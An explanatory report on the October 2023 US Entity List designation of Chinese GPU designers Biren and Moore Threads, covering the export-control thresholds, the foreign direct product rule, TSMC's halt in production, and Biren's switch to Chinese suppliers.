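# The US Entity List designation of Biren and Moore Threads, October 2023

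## Who are Biren and Moore Threads, and what could they still buy before October 2023?

Biren Technology and Moore Threads are Chinese companies that design graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images and now use them to train and run artificial intelligence. On 17 October 2023 the US Commerce Department added the two firms to its Entity List, naming 13 companies between them. Anyone sending a listed company goods, software or technology under US export control needs a licence. Neither firm owns a factory, so both rely on other companies to make their chips. After the listing, even a manufacturer outside the United States needed a US licence to make chips for them if it used US technology, and Washington normally refuses such licences.

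### The two firms

Zhang Wen, a former president of the face-recognition company SenseTime, started Biren in Shanghai in 2019. According to The Standard's *China AI chip firm Biren to launch Hong Kong IPO*, his co-founders include Jiao Guofang, who had worked at Qualcomm and Huawei. Many of the engineers came from Western chip companies. The chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reported in *How China’s Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions* that they included a large part of Nvidia's former Shanghai staff.

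Biren raised 1.1 billion yuan (about $155 million) in June 2020 in a round led by Qiming Venture Partners, IDG Capital and Walden International. GL Ventures, the venture arm of Hillhouse Capital, led a later round of 900 million yuan, as the Global Private Capital Association reported in *GL Ventures Leads USD130m Pre-Series B for Chinese AI Chip Manufacturer*. A unit of the state-backed Shanghai International Group also took part. In 2022 Biren was seeking funding at a valuation of $2.7 billion, according to Bloomberg's *TSMC Suspends Work for Chinese Chip Startup Amid US Curbs* (2022).

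Biren had little to sell in 2022. Its revenue that year was half a million yuan, all of it agency fees from three customers, while it spent just over a billion yuan on research and development. Sales of its own computing products began in 2023 and came to about 62 million yuan (roughly $9 million), 86 percent of it from one customer.

Moore Threads is a year younger than Biren. Zhang Jianzhong founded it in Beijing in October 2020, after running Nvidia's business in China. Its investors included Tencent, ByteDance, Sequoia Capital China, GGV Capital and Shenzhen Capital Group, and it raised $313 million in a single round in late 2021. It began with graphics cards, whereas Biren had gone straight to data-centre chips. In March 2022 Moore Threads announced the MTT S60 for desktop computers and the S2000 for servers, and showed *League of Legends* running on its hardware. A faster desktop card,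 the S80, followed. The chips were modest and made on a 12-nanometre process. (The number labels a generation of manufacturing; smaller means newer, with more transistors in the same area.) The S80 could do 14.4 trillion 32-bit operations a second and had 16 gigabytes of ordinary graphics memory.

### What a chip designer has to buy

Biren and Moore Threads are fabless, meaning they design chips and pay a foundry to manufacture them. This saves a young firm the cost of a factory but makes it dependent on outsiders at nearly every step.

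Engineers first design the chip with specialised software, a market that American companies lead. The design has to fit a particular manufacturing process, and the foundry supplies a design kit for each process that specifies what the factory can print. A firm that loses its foundry therefore has to redo much of the physical layout and test it again before another foundry can make the chip. Once the foundry has printed the wafers, it or a packaging company cuts them into individual pieces of silicon, called dies, and mounts these in a package. In a large AI chip, the package usually also holds high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. In 2022, HBM came almost entirely from two South Korean companies and one American one.

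Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, made Biren's chips on its 7-nanometre process. It packaged them using a method called CoWoS-S, which places dies and memory side by side on a slice of silicon that wires them together. The dies were harder to replace than the packaging. SemiAnalysis wrote that several Chinese companies could already do this general kind of packaging, but that no factory in China could yet make an AI chip this advanced.

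### The BR100

Biren launched its first chip, the BR100, in August 2022 and presented it the same month at Hot Chips, an annual engineering conference. ServeTheHome's *Biren BR100 GPU for Datacenter Compute and AI Workloads*, written during the talk, lists 77 billion transistors on 1,074 square millimetres of silicon, with 64 gigabytes of HBM. Nvidia's newest AI chip at the time, the H100, has 80 billion transistors. The BR100 consisted of two identical dies in one package, joined by a link that carried 896 gigabytes a second. A cheaper product, the BR104, used one die. TechPowerUp's *BIREN BR100 Detailed* (2022) gave the BR100's typical power draw as 550 watts.

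Biren claimed that the BR100 could perform 2,048 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, over 1,000 trillion on 16-bit numbers and 256 trillion on 32-bit numbers, and that it could match the H100. The journalist Zhang Tong reported in *Chinese tech firm launches GPU chip it claims marks new era* that Zhang Wen said the chip marked "a new era" for Chinese GPUs, and that the company put its peak performance at three times that of equivalent products.

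That last claim never got a proper public test in 2022. HotHardware's *Chinese Chip Company Releases 77 Billion Transistor BR100 GPU* called the August event "basically a paper launch" because Biren hadn't shown the chip working in public. TechNode's *Chinese startup Biren Technology reveals details of first GPU chip BR100* (2022) reports that Biren first did so at a Shanghai conference on 2 September, where a representative described the BR100 as a major rival to the H100 but gave no date for mass production. A month earlier, the company's president had promised mass production by the end of the year, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Biren Releases First GPU Chip With Higher Hash Rate Than Nvidia*.

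The smaller chip's performance is better documented. Biren entered the BR104 in MLPerf, a standard set of AI speed tests. Gwennap reported in *Hopper, Startups Debut MLPerf Scores* that it was the only chip apart from the H100 to outperform Nvidia's older A100. The H100 led per-chip performance on all six tests. So only three years after its founding, Biren had a single-die chip that could beat Nvidia's previous generation on at least some work. The only evidence for how its two-die chip compared with the current generation was Biren's own claims.

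The timing also looked good for Biren. Around the end of August, Nvidia disclosed that the US government now required a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China. This created demand for a domestic chip in the same class, which Biren could meet as long as TSMC could keep making its chip.

### The rule of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, issued rules aimed at the chips themselves. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2022) required a licence to export a chip to China if it met two criteria at once.

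This control applied only to chips that met two thresholds. The first was for computing power. A chip met it if its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it worked on, came to at least 4,800. A chip doing 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second reached that level (600 × 8 = 4,800), as did one doing 300 trillion 16-bit operations. The second threshold was for communication. The chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting both directions and excluding traffic to its own working memory. Developers train large AI models on many chips at once, so a fast chip is less useful to them if it can't pass on its results quickly.

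BIS used the highest figures that the manufacturer claimed for a chip in a manual or brochure. The transfer test also covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the stated rate, so lowering the rate with a setting that a customer could reverse would not exempt a chip.

BIS reached TSMC, which is in Taiwan, through a foreign direct product rule. Such a rule applies the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. If TSMC made a chip that passed both tests, it needed a licence to ship it to China. BIS would review the application under a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse unless the applicant showed good reason to approve. A company headquartered in China that had designed such a chip with certain US-controlled software also needed a licence to send the production files to a foundry abroad.

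Turning to a Chinese foundry had also become harder. The same rules restricted US tools and components for any factory in China making advanced logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, as the BIS official Kendler explained in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022). Biren's 7-nanometre chips and Moore Threads' 12-nanometre chips are both within that range. A Chinese factory might still have had the machines to make some of them, but it could no longer count on buying more from American suppliers. This made access to TSMC more valuable to any Chinese company designing such chips.

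What, then, could the two firms still buy? Most things. BIS extended its reach over 28 Chinese organisations that were already on the Entity List, and neither Biren nor Moore Threads was among them. For any chip that stayed under one of the two limits, both could go on buying design software, foundry work, packaging and HBM. Moore Threads had no difficulty here. On its 32-bit figure the S80 scores about 460 against the threshold of 4,800. Biren's position was tighter, as its own published figures show:

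| Chip | Computing test (limit 4,800) | Transfer rate in GB/s (limit 600) | Over both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BR100 as launched | 16,384 | 640 | Yes |
| BR100 after the change | 16,384 | 576 | No |
| BR104 | 8,192 | 384 | No |

### TSMC stops work, and Biren changes a number

The chip controls took effect on 21 October 2022. That day Bloomberg reported that Biren had concluded that its chips fell outside the criteria. But within days Bloomberg reported, citing one unnamed person, that TSMC had suspended production of advanced silicon for Biren. The person said TSMC hadn't yet decided whether the chips crossed the US threshold. TSMC said only that it complied with all relevant rules.

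The source said TSMC was reacting to public information that Biren's products outperformed the A100, a chip by then barred from China. Beating the A100 was not a test in the rule, but BIS had told everyone to go by the maker's highest published claim, and Biren had published high claims in August. A cautious supplier therefore had grounds to stop and check.

Early in November the Financial Times, citing six people, reported that Biren and Alibaba were both redesigning chips to bring them under the limits. Biren had changed the BR100's transfer rate from 640 to 576 gigabytes a second and hoped that TSMC could then produce it, according to TechNode's summary, *Alibaba and Biren slow chip performance to bypass US sanctions* (2022). An unnamed senior engineer at Biren told the newspaper that there were several ways to calculate the rate. Alibaba's chip unit faced a harder job with its own 5-nanometre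 design. A source at the unit expected the changes to take months and cost more than $10 million.

SemiAnalysis worked out that Biren had reached its new figure by specifying seven of the BR100's links to other GPUs, called BLink, instead of eight. Each link carried 64 gigabytes a second, and the chip's connection to the rest of the computer carried another 128. Eight links gave a total of 512 + 128 = 640 gigabytes a second, and seven gave 448 + 128 = 576. The change cut the chip's stated transfer rate by a tenth but did not reduce its computing power, which on Biren's figures remained more than three times the limit.

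It isn't clear how much of the change was made in the hardware. The Financial Times' sources described a redesign, while SemiAnalysis described a shorter specification and an updated website, and pointed out that the US government couldn't check whether the eighth link was really disabled. SemiAnalysis also objected that the rule gave no guidance on wafers shipped before packaging and didn't settle whether "integrated circuit" meant a single die or the finished package. Each Biren die had that 896-gigabyte link to its twin, which alone would put the die over the limit. SemiAnalysis considered even the BR104 a risk, because a packaging company in China could plausibly take the dies out of two of them and build a BR100.

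The rule allowed companies to design chips to stay within its limits, so SemiAnalysis's charge of evasion seems too strong for that step alone. Nvidia did the same. It sold Chinese customers the A800, apparently an A100 with its transfer rate cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and said openly that the chip met the US government's "clear test for reduced export control", as quoted in eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*. Nvidia added that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit. There was no such assurance for Biren's chip, and it is unclear whether that chip matched its new specification.

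The BIS rule applied to chips, so a company could comply by changing its chip. In October 2023 BIS closed off this workaround by dropping the transfer-rate threshold, as the law firm Simpson Thacher explained in *U.S. Comprehensive Upgrade of Its Controls on Semiconductor Exports to China* (2023). But a designer can still build a chip just below a new threshold, and the change does not restrict a firm like Moore Threads, whose cards had never come near the old one. Designation applies the licence requirement to the customer, so neither firm could regain access to TSMC's factories by designing a slower chip.

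## What did the designation do, and what reasons did the US government give?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the designation on 17 October 2023, alongside a rule that replaced its 2022 chip thresholds. Its notice in the Federal Register, *Entity List Additions* (2023), lists 13 companies. Seven have Biren in their names, with three in Shanghai and one each in Beijing, Guangzhou, Hangzhou and Zhuhai. Three are Moore Threads companies, in Beijing, Chengdu and Shanghai. The other three are Light Cloud (Hangzhou) Technology, Superburning Semiconductor (Nanjing) and Suzhou Xinyan Holdings. BIS didn't state in the notice which group these three belong to, but on its website it described all 13 as two Chinese entities and their subsidiaries, so each presumably belongs to one or the other.

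### The licence requirement

The licence requirement covers everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary American goods that other Chinese firms can buy freely. For a chip designer, the most serious loss is probably design software. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews licence applications under a presumption of denial. The EAR contain licence exceptions, which are standing permissions for particular kinds of trade. But BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* bars suppliers from using these exceptions for a designated company unless that company's entry allows it, and none of these 13 entries does.

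The requirement took effect immediately and without public comment, a month before the new chip thresholds. The Bureau of Industry and Security didn't explain the speed in the notice, but it probably wanted to prevent stockpiling. In its reply to complaints about the 2022 rules, it argued that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and components. A fabless company with a month's warning could likewise have placed one last large order.

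BIS let a shipment go ahead without the new licence before 16 November if, on 17 October, it was already aboard a carrier on its way to port under an actual order. The last sentence of the clause allowing this puts the cut-off at midnight on 17 October, which would leave almost no grace period and looks like a drafting error. Wafers still in a factory did not qualify, even if they were nearly finished.

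The decision came from the End-User Review Committee, which is chaired by the Commerce Department and includes the State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one or change its entry, so any one department can keep a company on the list. It has historically been reluctant to grant removals, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Expands Entity List Controls*. BIS may remove a company that has stopped the activity behind its designation and is unlikely to resume it, or that no longer poses a significant risk. For Biren and Moore Threads that activity is developing advanced chips, so on a strict reading they would have to give up their business to qualify.

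### Footnote 4 and its two tests

A licence requirement for items subject to the EAR would have little effect on TSMC if its wafers, like most goods made abroad, were not subject to the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore marked all 13 entries with footnote 4, which applies an especially broad foreign direct product rule. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets two tests, both of which an item must meet for the rule to apply.

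An item meets the manufacturing test if it is the direct product of certain technology or software under US control, drawn from 18 categories in electronics, computing, telecommunications and information security. It also meets the test if it comes from a plant, or a "major component" of a plant, that is itself the product of such US technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, wherever it was built, so one essential machine based on US technology is enough.

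The customer test is met if the supplier has "knowledge" that a designated company is a party to the deal, for example as purchaser or end user. It is also met if the supplier knows that the item will go into, or help to develop or produce, some part, component or equipment that a designated company makes, buys or orders. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't protect itself by failing to ask.

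If Biren orders a wafer from TSMC, TSMC needs a US licence before it can deliver, and BIS will presumably refuse. The wafer meets the manufacturing test because TSMC uses American machines for essential steps, and it meets the customer test because Biren is the purchaser. The law firm Hughes Hubbard interprets the measure the same way in *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*, and adds that it covers deliveries to parties acting on Biren's behalf. The measure also applies if an intermediary places the order, since the wafer will end up in a component that Biren ordered, but only if TSMC knows this or has good reason to suspect it.

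The rule also covers products other than processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) includes a table that lists the output footnote 4 covers as "any item". A South Korean company selling high-bandwidth memory to Biren would have to apply the same two tests, as would a Taiwanese company packaging Biren's chips.

If Biren orders the wafer from a Shanghai foundry that etches or inspects it on an American machine, both tests are again met. The licence requirement also covers transfers within a country, so the foundry formally needs a US licence to send the wafer across the city.

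The rule is much harder to enforce against a Chinese foundry than against TSMC. A wafer made and used in China never crosses a border where customs officers could stop it, and US officials can check a site in China only with Beijing's cooperation. Washington's main leverage over a Chinese foundry is the foundry's need for American machines and parts, which the October 2022 rules had already restricted for factories making advanced chips. TSMC has much more to lose by ignoring the rule because it depends on American equipment and customers.

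### Why a slower chip no longer helped

The thresholds that BIS issued the same day apply to chips whoever designed them. With the transfer-rate limit gone, they rely on two measures:

Total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area (in square millimetres)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula doubles the number of multiply-accumulates because manufacturers' data sheets count each one as two operations. For a published figure, the calculation is therefore the same as in the 2022 computing test. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result is used. The applicable die area covers logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the raised type that foundries use in advanced processes.

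A data-centre chip now needs a licence for export to China if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. For example, a 200-square-millimetre die with a TPP of 2,000 has a density of 10 and needs a licence, even though its TPP is less than half of 4,800. The density measure is meant to stop buyers from combining several small dies into one powerful processor. Hsiao (2023) reported in *US expands curbs to stop China's chiplet advancement and some DUV acquisition* that the measure was aimed at China's progress with this technique.

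BIS also set a lower tier for data-centre chips. It covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92. Sellers of these chips could use a new licence exception by notifying BIS and waiting 25 days to see whether it objected. The controls exclude chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres.

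The BR100 keeps its 2022 score of 16,384 (1,024 × 16), based on Biren's published figures. Dividing that score by the chip's 1,074 square millimetres of silicon gives a density of about 15.3. Moore Threads' S80 desktop card still scores only 461 (14.4 × 32).

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Over the October 2023 thresholds? | Covered by footnote 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biren BR100 | 16,384 | 15.3 | Yes | Yes |
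| Biren BR104 | 8,192 | 15.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Moore Threads S80 | 461 | Irrelevant at this TPP | No | Yes |

The last column assumes that the foundry uses American technology or equipment, as TSMC does. The BR104's density assumes that its single die has half the BR100's area.

Under the chip thresholds alone, Biren could have returned to TSMC by reducing the TPP of a BR100-sized chip to below 2,400, about a seventh of the original figure, which would have taken it out of both tiers. Moore Threads would not have had to change anything. Footnote 4, however, applies to both firms regardless of chip speed. Suppliers also can't use the notification exception, because BIS specified that it doesn't override the Entity List.

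Designation also makes the foundry's job simpler. To apply footnote 4, a foundry only has to recognise the customer, whereas to apply the chip thresholds it has to know how fast the customer's design will run. As a warning sign for foundries, BIS said that a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory probably needs a licence. The BR100, with 77 billion transistors, fits that description. The BR104 has about half as many and does not, although its TPP is well over the limit.

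### The stated reason, and whether it is enough

BIS said the 13 companies were involved in developing advanced computing chips, which "can be used" to provide AI capabilities that further the development of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance. It concluded that this activity was contrary to US national security and foreign policy interests. BIS named no military customer of Biren or Moore Threads in the notice, and it described no transfer of chips to the Chinese armed forces or police.

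The other official reasons concern China in general. BIS wrote in the chip rule that China seeks to use advanced chips and supercomputers to develop AI models, as part of a goal to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. According to The Washington Times (2023), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that the day's rules would "further shut off pathways to evade our restrictions". Verdict reported that she also said the controls protected technologies with clear national security or human rights implications, and that China would keep importing billions of dollars' worth of American semiconductors.

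The law requires more than a general concern. BIS must have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a company has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, is involved in them, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The EAR illustrate such activities with five examples:

- supporting terrorists
- strengthening the armed forces of governments that sponsor terrorism
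- supplying conventional weapons in a manner contrary to US interests
- preventing US officials from checking how a buyer uses controlled goods
- other conduct that risks breaking the export rules

Designing a commercial processor isn't much like any of these examples, but they are only illustrative. BIS treated chip development itself as the harmful activity, so the only specific fact it needed was that the firms develop advanced chips, and Biren had publicly advertised that it did.

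China's Commerce Ministry said Washington was stretching the concept of national security and abusing export controls, and called the measures unilateral bullying. The complaint about national security has some merit. If developing a good enough AI chip is sufficient grounds for designation, any Chinese company that does so qualifies, regardless of how its customers use the chip.

There is a reasonable case for acting on capability alone, though, because AI chips are general-purpose. A processor that recommends products for a retailer could also train a system that picks out military targets. A designer that sells through server makers and cloud companies may never learn what the final users do. If BIS waited for proof of a military transfer, the chips would already be in use by the time it acted. BIS had also applied the same reasoning to American firms, since Nvidia needs a licence to sell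 an H100 to any company in China, even if the buyer has no military ties. It would be odd to refuse Chinese buyers Nvidia's chip on these grounds while letting TSMC make an equivalent for Biren.

This argument justifies controlling the BR100, but the new thresholds already did that. The designation added control over everything below them, such as weaker chips, design software and laboratory equipment. The case for restricting these has to rest on future risk. A firm can use the money and experience it earns from permitted chips to design better ones. The legal standard allows this argument because it covers the risk of *becoming* involved, but BIS didn't make that argument in the notice.

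The gap matters most for Moore Threads, because its S80 fell below the thresholds for advanced chips that BIS published the same day. BIS may have known of more powerful designs in development, or it may have judged that a company run by Nvidia's former head in China would soon produce an advanced chip, but it published no evidence for either.

### What naming companies leaves out

The designation applied only to the companies it named. A rival Chinese designer, or a new firm founded by former Biren engineers, could still order from TSMC as long as its chips stayed under the thresholds.

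The two groups could also set up new subsidiaries. BIS traditionally applied a "legally distinct" standard, as the law firm Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains. Under this standard, the restrictions cover the listed companies and any part of them that isn't a separate legal person, such as a branch. They don't automatically cover a separately incorporated subsidiary, even if a listed company wholly owns it.

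Setting up a new subsidiary would not completely free a designated company from the restrictions. If the subsidiary bought wafers for a product that Biren had ordered, and the foundry knew this, the customer test in footnote 4 would still apply. BIS can also tell a supplier that a particular buyer may be acting as a front for a designated company and that sales to it need a licence, but only once BIS has found out about the buyer.

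In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close this gap. Its *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* automatically applied the same restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by one or more Entity List companies. Indirect and combined holdings counted, so two listed companies with a quarter of the shares each would be enough. The change extended to the Entity List's foreign direct product rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *Commerce Expands EAR End User Controls with New 50 Percent Rule*. A foundry would therefore have had to check a customer's owners as well as its name.

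The affiliates rule was in force for only about six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. BIS gave no reason for the extension, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) linked it to the trade truce between the two countries. China likewise extended the suspension of its own measures against certain American companies for two months from 10 November 2026. Its Commerce Ministry attributed this to an understanding reached in trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). As of early December 2026, the older standard still applies, and a separately incorporated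 subsidiary of Biren or Moore Threads is not automatically covered unless BIS has named it.

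## How did the two firms respond, and who could still make their chips?

Both firms objected immediately. Moore Threads said it strongly protested and was still assessing the effect. Biren said it would appeal to the US government and asked it to reconsider. More than two years later, Biren still said it might apply for removal from the Entity List in future.

In early November 2023 Zhang Jianzhong, the founder of Moore Threads, told his staff in a letter that there was no darkest hour for Chinese GPUs. He also announced job cuts in the letter but did not say how many. Biren says it had about 30 employees doing research and development in the United States. It ended that work after the designation and passed their duties to engineers in China.

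### What the designation cost Biren

The prospectus for Biren's Hong Kong IPO gives the fullest account of the damage (Biren Technology, 2025). It lists eight designated companies in Biren's group, including one formerly called Suzhou Xinyan Holdings, whose group the Bureau of Industry and Security had not identified. By elimination, the other two unexplained names, Light Cloud and Superburning Semiconductor, presumably belong to Moore Threads.

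Biren booked a "special loss on certain assets" of 108.7 million yuan (about $15 million) in 2023 and attributed it directly to the designation. The loss covered prepayments, inventories, equipment and intangible assets such as licences. Management expected BIS to refuse any licence application for the affected equipment and intangible assets, so it wrote off their full value. Tom's Hardware's *Biren kicks off Hong Kong IPO* reports only that the designation "contributed to" the loss. The special loss was about 6 percent of the 1.74 billion yuan Biren lost that year.

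Biren wrote off assets it already owned, although some of them may have remained usable. Biren Technology explains that a designated company may keep using controlled items it obtained before 17 October 2023, but may not obtain more of them or updated versions. A prepayment for goods that can no longer arrive is worth less, and design software loses value once its owner can't update it. Biren also says that it took a conservative approach and wrote down every asset whose value the designation had put in doubt.

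The write-off also leaves out most of the cost of changing suppliers. Biren says it spent time and money finding and testing replacements but gives no total.

Biren's purchases are a better measure of its exposure to US controls. By its own assessment, it bought 323.8 million yuan of items subject to the EAR in 2022 and 170.7 million yuan in 2023. Its disclosures about its largest suppliers imply total purchases of roughly 640 million and 510 million yuan in those years, so about half of what it bought in 2022, and a third in 2023, was subject to the EAR. It isn't clear whether the items Biren counted include wafers from TSMC, which footnote 4 brought under the EAR only when Biren was the customer. Biren says it has bought nothing subject to the EAR since the designation.

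### Replacing the suppliers

After the designation, Biren asked its suppliers whether their products were subject to the EAR and checked the origins of the products itself. If the answer was unclear, its designated companies were not to buy. It then stopped buying the affected items from their previous suppliers. By December 2025 it had contracts with Chinese replacements in every category:

| What Biren needed | Chinese suppliers engaged |
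|---|---|
| Ready-made circuit blocks for its designs | 4, plus in-house work |
| Chip design software | 5 |
| Emulators, which imitate a chip before it exists | 2 |
| Design services, such as physical layout | 6, plus in-house work |
| Chip manufacturing, packaging and testing | 5 |
| HBM, substrates and other materials | 3 |
| Servers for design and testing | 4 |
| Office software | 2 |

Some of this work began in 2022, when Biren started to develop circuit blocks that it had previously bought from an American company, including one that manages memory addresses and one that generates the chip's timing signal. Biren says the blocks cost about as much to develop as to buy.

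Biren claims that the Chinese products match the old ones in quality and performance for most categories. For design software, where American companies lead the market, that is hard to accept without a test, and Biren has published no comparison. The Chinese software suppliers that Biren describes have between 100 and just over 300 employees. They may well be able to supply particular tools, but it is unclear whether their tools can take a very large AI chip through every stage of design. Biren could also keep using older foreign software for as long as its existing licences allowed, which would make the change less abrupt.

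Biren's industry consultant judged that the Chinese manufacturing and packaging companies were behind Biren's previous suppliers before the designation, and estimated that making chips with them cost about 10 percent more. Biren considers their technology good enough for its products.

Most surprisingly, Biren describes its new suppliers of materials as Chinese memory companies and Chinese makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), substrates and circuit-board components, although HBM came almost entirely from South Korean and American companies in 2022. It doesn't name the suppliers or say which generation of HBM they provide, or how much. In December 2024 the United States also restricted HBM sales to all of China. This barely changed the legal restrictions on a firm under footnote 4, but it made foreign memory harder to obtain through a Chinese company that wasn't designated.

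### Old stock or new chips?

Biren began mass production of its BR106 chip in January 2023, nine months before the designation, and could lawfully sell the stock it already had. It held inventories of 173.5 million yuan at the end of 2023, and its cost of sales for 2024 was 157.6 million yuan. On those figures alone, old stock could have supplied nearly everything it sold in 2024.

Old stock can't account for Biren's sales in 2025. Biren Technology's *2025 Annual Report* shows that the cost of sales rose to 477.6 million yuan, bringing the total for 2024 and 2025 to 635.2 million. Even if all the inventory at the end of 2023 and the whole special loss had consisted of usable chips, they would have come to only 282.2 million yuan, less than half of what Biren needed. The comparison is rough, because cost of sales also includes tooling and software testing. But inventories grew over the same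 period, to 948.6 million yuan at the end of 2025, so Biren must have been buying on a large scale.

In the first half of 2025, Biren bought about 880 million yuan of goods and services, compared with roughly 510 million in all of 2024. Its largest supplier accounted for 35 percent of the 2025 purchases, up from 20 percent in 2023. This is consistent with a growing dependence on one foundry, although Biren doesn't disclose what that supplier sells.

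Biren's products are another clue to which foundry it uses. It started mass production of a second chip, the BR110, in October 2024, a year after the designation barred it from using TSMC without a licence. It also sells the BR166, which joins two BR106 dies in one package. A Chinese packaging company could assemble a BR166 from dies made before the designation, so the BR166 alone is weak evidence about the foundry.

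Together, the figures make it very likely that Chinese foundries now supply most of Biren's chips. They don't rule out that a supplier sold Biren some older wafers from abroad.

Moore Threads disclosed less, and did not name its foundry. The obvious candidate is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry, which has made 14-nanometre chips since 2019 and later began making 7-nanometre ones. Moore Threads' early 12-nanometre cards were technically easier to move to a Chinese foundry than Biren's chips. But naming SMIC is an inference from what it can make, not from evidence of a contract. The same is true for Biren, which describes its manufacturing, packaging and testing suppliers only as Chinese companies with between 500 and more than 20,000 employees. A supplier at the upper end of that range could be a very large foundry or a very large packaging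 company.

### What a Chinese foundry can't easily provide

Chinese foundries can't buy extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest layers of the newest chips in a single pass, so they have to print such layers in several passes on older machines. TSMC's first 7-nanometre process didn't use extreme-ultraviolet machines either, so a chip like the BR100 can be made this way. Printing much finer features is harder because each extra pass takes machine time and can introduce defects.

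Large AI chips suffer most from defects. A simple model gives the share of working dies, or yield, as:

Yield = e^(−A × D)

Here A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the average number of defects per square centimetre. Each half of the BR100 has an area of about 5.4 square centimetres. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 58 percent of such dies would work. With 0.5 defects, only 7 percent would. Halving the area of the die at the higher defect rate would raise the yield to 26 percent. (The defect rates are illustrations, not measurements from any foundry.)

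To address this problem, Biren divides a processor into smaller dies and joins them in the package. It has also changed what it calls its harvest strategy, which in chipmaking means switching off the faulty parts of a die and selling the rest as a slower product. And it redesigned its computing core so that signals pass through fewer layers of logic, which lets the chip run at a higher frequency. These techniques would also be useful at TSMC, but Biren presents them specifically as ways to get more out of its Chinese suppliers.

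Biren's contracts may partly explain why it would pay only 10 percent more even if Chinese yields are much lower. Biren pays an agreed unit price, and the supplier has to compensate it if the yield falls below the agreed level, so the foundry bears some of the cost of bad dies. A foundry might accept this to gain experience, or because it has public support. In either case, Biren could be paying less than it costs China to make the chip.

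We can also infer little about quantity from price. Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, needs the same kind of advanced capacity at SMIC, and a small customer with a contract can still have to wait for wafers. Biren Technology says it built up inventories partly to make its supply chain more resilient. In the same report, it calls supply-chain safety "of strategic importance" and plans to diversify its sources, which suggests it doesn't consider the problem solved.

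### The later rules on foundries

In January 2025 BIS told foundries to presume that any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below exceeded the threshold for advanced AI chips. A foundry can overcome this presumption if BIS has approved or authorised the chip's designer, or if the finished chip is confirmed to have fewer than 30 billion transistors. That confirmation must come from a packaging company approved by BIS, or from the foundry itself if it packages the chip outside China. The transistor limit rises in later years for chips without HBM that an approved company packages.

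Biren and Moore Threads already needed a licence for any wafer from TSMC, so they lost no lawful orders because of the presumption, but it made evasion harder. A front company with a plausible story might get past footnote 4's knowledge test. Under the presumption, an unknown designer must show that its chip is permitted even if nobody suspects a link to Biren. A chip like the BR104, with about 38 billion transistors, would not qualify for the basic transistor exemption.

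It was still disputed whether Chinese designers that BIS had not designated could lawfully use TSMC. BIS issued guidance in May 2026, and a further rule tightening the controls on foundries has been in force since 19 November 2026. The dispute had little direct legal importance for Biren and Moore Threads, since footnote 4 applied to them either way. But it mattered a good deal commercially, because while a Chinese rival could use TSMC, the two firms had to compete with chips made on a worse process.

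Closing TSMC to more Chinese designers would remove that disadvantage but could create another, because the rivals would also need Chinese foundries and would compete for the same scarce capacity. For a firm already under footnote 4, this competition probably matters more than any new licence requirement at TSMC.

### Are Biren's suppliers really domestic?

Biren replied in November 2026 that its manufacturing and packaging suppliers are now domestic, which agrees with its filings. It had already reported in its prospectus that it had found Chinese suppliers, or developed its own substitutes, for the affected items it needed, and that it was not buying controlled items from the United States. "Manufactured in China" is part of the mission it set out in March 2026. Its purchases since 2024 are also far too large for it to have been relying on old stock.

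The stronger claim in the filings, that these suppliers' products fall outside US control, is doubtful. Biren says that each replacement supplier has certified this. But under footnote 4, a Chinese foundry's wafers for Biren fall under the EAR if even one essential machine is based on US technology. Chinese foundries have bought American equipment for years, so an advanced production line very likely contains some.

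Biren's American lawyers concluded that the company had complied with the rules in all material respects, including when it ordered chips from foundries. They relied on information from Biren, which relied on its suppliers' certificates. An outsider can't check those certificates without the foundry's name and a list of its machines. The suppliers may have found a way to make the chips without covered equipment, they may be reading the rule more narrowly than BIS does, or some of the certificates may be wrong.

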